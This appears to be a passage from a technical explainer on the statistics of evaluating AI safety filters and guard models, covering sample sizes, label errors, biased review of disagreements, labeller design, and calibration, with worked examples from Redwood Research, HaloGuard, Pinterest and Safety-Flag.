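| 1% | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 0.05% | 120,000 | 600,000 | 6 million |

The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because harmless items are plentiful. With 1,000 of them, a team can estimate a rate of 2% to within about one percentage point.

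Suppose a filter has scored a million outputs, and a team labels 4,500 of them. The team needs fewer labels to find each harmful output if it labels a larger share of the high-scoring outputs than of the rest. It then groups the outputs by score and weights each group's results by the group's share of the million, so that labelling more high scorers doesn't bias the estimate.

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the group |
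|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2,000 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| All lower scores | 988,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 to about 990 |

The team has found 255 harmful items, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. The first two groups suggest a miss rate of about 5%. But by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the last group, or about 990 outputs, could be harmful, so the miss rate could be as high as 51%. Lowering that limit from 990 outputs to 50 would take about 59,000 labels from the last group.

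Oversampling high-scoring items works well for harm that the filter nearly caught, but not for harm that it scores close to zero. Choosing items by a second classifier's scores can help if that classifier makes different mistakes from the filter.

### Redwood Research's test on 100,000 snippets

Redwood Research's filter for injuries in stories shows how large such a test can get. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on fan fiction and had it continue three sentences of a story with a fourth. The filter, a language model with 304 million parameters, had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury to a character, with illness and death counted as injuries.

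The training set had 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Injuries were rare, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those with the words "sliced" and "sword" but no food words like "bread". About 10% of the training snippets contained an injury.

The researchers collected 100,033 test snippets without searching for injuries, and 2,447 of them (2.4%) contained one. Two people labelled every snippet, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. The test therefore took about 200,000 judgments, more than the number of snippets in the training set.

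Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%, as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. The filter therefore blocked a sentence even when it estimated only a tiny probability of injury, and the generator then tried again, up to 100 times. People judged quality by comparing filtered and unfiltered continuations of 5,000 story openings. A score of 50% means they liked both equally.

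The researchers tested four versions of the filter. The baseline learned only from ordinary snippets, while the other three also trained on examples that people or a language model had written to fool earlier versions. In the last version, this extra training doubled the time people needed to find a new failure with a special editing tool, from 13 to 26 minutes.

| Filter | Misses among 2,447 injuries | False alarm rate | Quality |
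|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With examples written by people | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With reworded examples added | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted examples added | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Blocking a quarter of harmless sentences barely affected quality. The 95% confidence interval included 50% for three of the filters, and for the fourth it ended at 49.9%. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so the generator can easily replace a blocked sentence. A false alarm rate of 25% would reduce quality more if only a few answers were acceptable, as with a medical question. Ziegler and colleagues say their result still needs testing on other kinds of text.

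Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.30%. So even 100,000 test snippets were not enough to show that the miss rate was below 0.1%.

The researchers estimated that 0.003% of the sentences released by the combined system with the baseline filter introduced an injury, or about one in 33,000, compared with about one in 41 without a filter. They put the upper limit at 0.007% but warn that this is probably too low, because they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, which can't account for rare misses that never appeared in the test.

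The test also couldn't rank the four filters, because the best and the worst differed by one snippet. If two filters are equally good, a snippet that only one of them misses is equally likely to be missed by either. Even if the same filter missed all such snippets, there would have to be at least six before chance became an unlikely explanation (about 3%). The baseline and the second filter differed on only one injury, so the test would need to be about six times as large, or 600,000 snippets, to tell them apart. The baseline and the last filter each missed one injury that the other caught, so there is no reason to prefer either.

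Some of the snippets counted as misses may not be injurious. The four filters missed four different snippets between them, and the researchers called only one of these clearly injurious. In another, a character tells a friend "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could mean the friend had been hurt or just drunk. People labelling the training data could answer "unsure", but a misunderstanding with the labelling company removed that option for the test data. There were 391 disputed labels and only two or three misses, so a few different decisions by the third labeller could have changed the result.

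### Wrong labels in the test

When a filter rarely misses anything, wrong test labels can account for nearly all of its apparent misses. Suppose that a share r of the items marked harmful are really harmless. The filter misses a share m of the truly harmful ones. It also releases a share 1 − f of the mislabelled ones, where f is its false alarm rate, and the test counts each of these correct decisions as a miss. Together:

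measured miss rate = (1 − r)m + r(1 − f)

With r = 5%, m = 0.1% and f = 2%, the measured miss rate is 5.0%, about 50 times the true one. A filter that never missed anything would score 4.9%, so it would take a huge sample to tell the two apart. Raising the false alarm rate makes the result look better. If f were 50%, the measured miss rate would fall to 2.6%, because the filter would block half of the mislabelled items.

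Redwood needed two labellers per snippet because one labeller's mistakes could have far outnumbered the filter's real misses. If both labellers made random slips at the same rate, their 391 disagreements imply that each mislabelled about 0.2% of snippets. A single labeller would have marked about 190 harmless snippets as injurious, or 7% of the "injurious" labels. The baseline filter would have released about three quarters of these, so the measured miss rate would have been above 5% instead of 0.08%. With two labellers, the expected number of snippets that both get wrong is below one. Using a single labeller would have raised the measured miss rate less if the disagreements were mostly about borderline snippets, since the filter probably blocked many of those.

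The formula assumes the mislabelled items are typical harmless ones. If they look harmful, the filter blocks more of them, and the measured rate is closer to the true rate.

Errors in the other direction can hide real misses, especially if the training labels contain the same mistakes.

A team can recheck every item marked harmful, since even a very large test contains only a few thousand of them. Harmful items marked harmless are much harder to find, because they are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of correctly labelled harmless items.

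### When a developer corrects only its own failures

*HaloGuard 1.0*, which describes the filter trained on synthetic examples from a written constitution, tried to remove label errors from the filter's benchmark results. It reviewed 1,420 cases in which the filter disagreed with an English benchmark and judged each one against the constitution. It decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases and the filter in 648, and left 41 undecided.

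Nearly all the corrections reduced the number of misses. The developers judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts wrongly labeled as harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". They attributed only 3% of the false alarms to errors in the benchmark. After the corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

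Many of the corrections seem reasonable, and the developers accepted blame for most of the false alarms. But a more permissive policy would produce the same pattern, because it would turn many misses into correct decisions but leave the false alarms as errors. So some of the 731 labels may be correct under the benchmark's own rules.

The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they had not reviewed every failure and still counted undecided cases as errors. However, they reviewed only failures. If the benchmark and the filter made the same mistake, nobody checked it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items marked harmful and 1,000 marked harmless, with these errors:

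- Of the items marked harmful, 100 are really harmless. The filter releases 60 of them and blocks 40. It also misses 45 of the 900 truly harmful ones.
- Of the items marked harmless, 50 are really harmful. The filter blocks 20 of them and releases 30. It also blocks 38 of the 950 truly harmless ones.

| Labels used | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| Corrected only where the filter disagreed | 4.7% | 3.7% |
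| All corrected | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Reviewing only the cases where the filter and the label disagree makes both rates look better than they are. The review removes 80 errors that were wrongly counted against the filter, but it misses 70 real errors where the filter agreed with a wrong label.

Medical researchers have long known this problem from diagnostic tests, where they call the practice discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. When a new test and an imperfect older one disagree about a patient, researchers use a third test to decide, but they don't retest the patients on whom the first two agree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says the practice is usually not recommended because its estimates are biased. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also warns against it.

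A fairer audit of HaloGuard would relabel a random sample of the benchmark items, including those the filter apparently got right. The reviewers would not see the filter's outputs and would preferably come from outside the company.

### How many people should label each item

Redwood could manage with two labellers per snippet because people rarely disagree about injuries. They disagree much more about what is offensive or unsafe. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, used data from such tasks to simulate how Google and others could best spend a labelling budget. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of people per item from 1 to 500, then checked how reliably each combination showed that one model was better than another.

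One study found that the usual one to five people per item is often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Labelling more items helps more than adding people per item if a model only has to match the majority vote, but adding people is better if the test should also distinguish a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

With the right design, about 1,000 labels in total could give reproducible comparisons between models. That doesn't mean 1,000 labels can prove that a filter has a very low miss rate. If ten people label each item, 1,000 labels cover only 100 items. Even if all 100 were harmful and the filter caught every one, its true miss rate could still be 3%.

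A company can also use better labellers instead of more of them. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe a "golden set" that policy specialists label and the company uses to grade everyone else. It deliberately contains many rare and borderline cases. To fill gaps, specialists first label the items that a classifier scores as least similar to those already in the set. Because the items are not sampled at random, the set can reveal weaknesses but can't show how often they matter in ordinary traffic.

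Tian and colleagues also measure how often labellers agree with each other and with the specialists. If labellers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they have probably all misunderstood the same rule.

The table compares several labellers with a single non-specialist on adult content. Pinterest published only the differences, in percentage points.

| Labeller | Share of violations caught | False alarm rate |
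|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Although their instructions were meant to balance the two kinds of error, the language models raised many more false alarms than people did. The single person's false alarm rate must have been at least 2.8%, so Gemini's was at least 50%. Gemini's rate would be lower on ordinary content, which is easier to judge. But even a much lower rate would be too high for labels used to test a filter on rare harm, because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones.

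Pinterest nevertheless replaced three-person majority votes with language model labels to estimate how common violations are, which cut the cost more than 30-fold. It regularly tests the model on new golden-set items to catch declining quality. It also repeats the test on an old version of the set. Neither the content nor the model has changed in that test, so any change in the results points to a technical fault.

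### What a small test can show

Finding large differences between models takes far fewer labels than proving a low miss rate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and guard models on the same set of about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from each of seven benchmarks.

| General-purpose model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 19.4% | 9.7% |
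| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

Llama flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful content. Accuracy alone wouldn't show that they fail in opposite ways. Half as many items would have been enough to rank the models the same way. But even catching all 700 or so harmful items would show only that a filter's miss rate was below about 0.4%.

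The direction of the errors depended partly on which letter stood for which answer. The models answered "A" to flag an item or "B" to release it. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, and in four of the 12 cases the model switched from making mostly one kind of error to making mostly the other. All four cases involved OLMo or Gemma, so OLMo's high miss rate may partly reflect a preference for the answer "B".

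The four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm.

Hu also calculated which general-purpose model would have the lowest expected loss at different base rates. The formula was (1 − p)f + λpm, where p is the share of content that is harmful, f is the false-alarm rate, m is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo had the lowest loss when 1% of content was harmful, but the comparison left out using no filter. With p = 1% and λ = 1, the loss is 0.10 for OLMo and 0.01 for blocking nothing. Blocking nothing still has the lower loss if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

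### Why scores can't replace test labels

A team might avoid all this labelling if the filter's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 1% of the items that score 0.01 are harmful. The team could then estimate how many harmful items the filter released by adding up the scores of the released items.

Guard models are not calibrated nearly well enough for that. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. It grouped decisions by the model's confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct decisions. The average gap, weighted by group size, was 14.4 percentage points for the best model on prompts and 11.4 for the best on responses. The models were usually too confident. On one set of prompts designed to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but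 a gap of 34.9 points.

Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence. It converts each score s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), divides them by a number T, and converts the result back to a score. With T = 6, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. Choosing T takes some labelled items, but T is the only number to choose. In Hu's test, the best values of T for the six main general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction made the average gap 2.8 to 6 times smaller.

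The correction doesn't help the filter find more harm. Scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5 and the order of the items stays the same, so the filter makes the same misses and false alarms. A harmful item that the filter scored near zero still ranks below every item it scored with less confidence.

Scores that are calibrated on a benchmark can also be far too high in real traffic. Half of Hu's test items were harmful. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, and the harmful and harmless items are each like those in the test, an item with a calibrated score of 0.5 has only a 1% chance of being harmful. A team can correct the scores if it knows what share of its traffic is harmful, but estimating that share takes labels from a random sample of the traffic.
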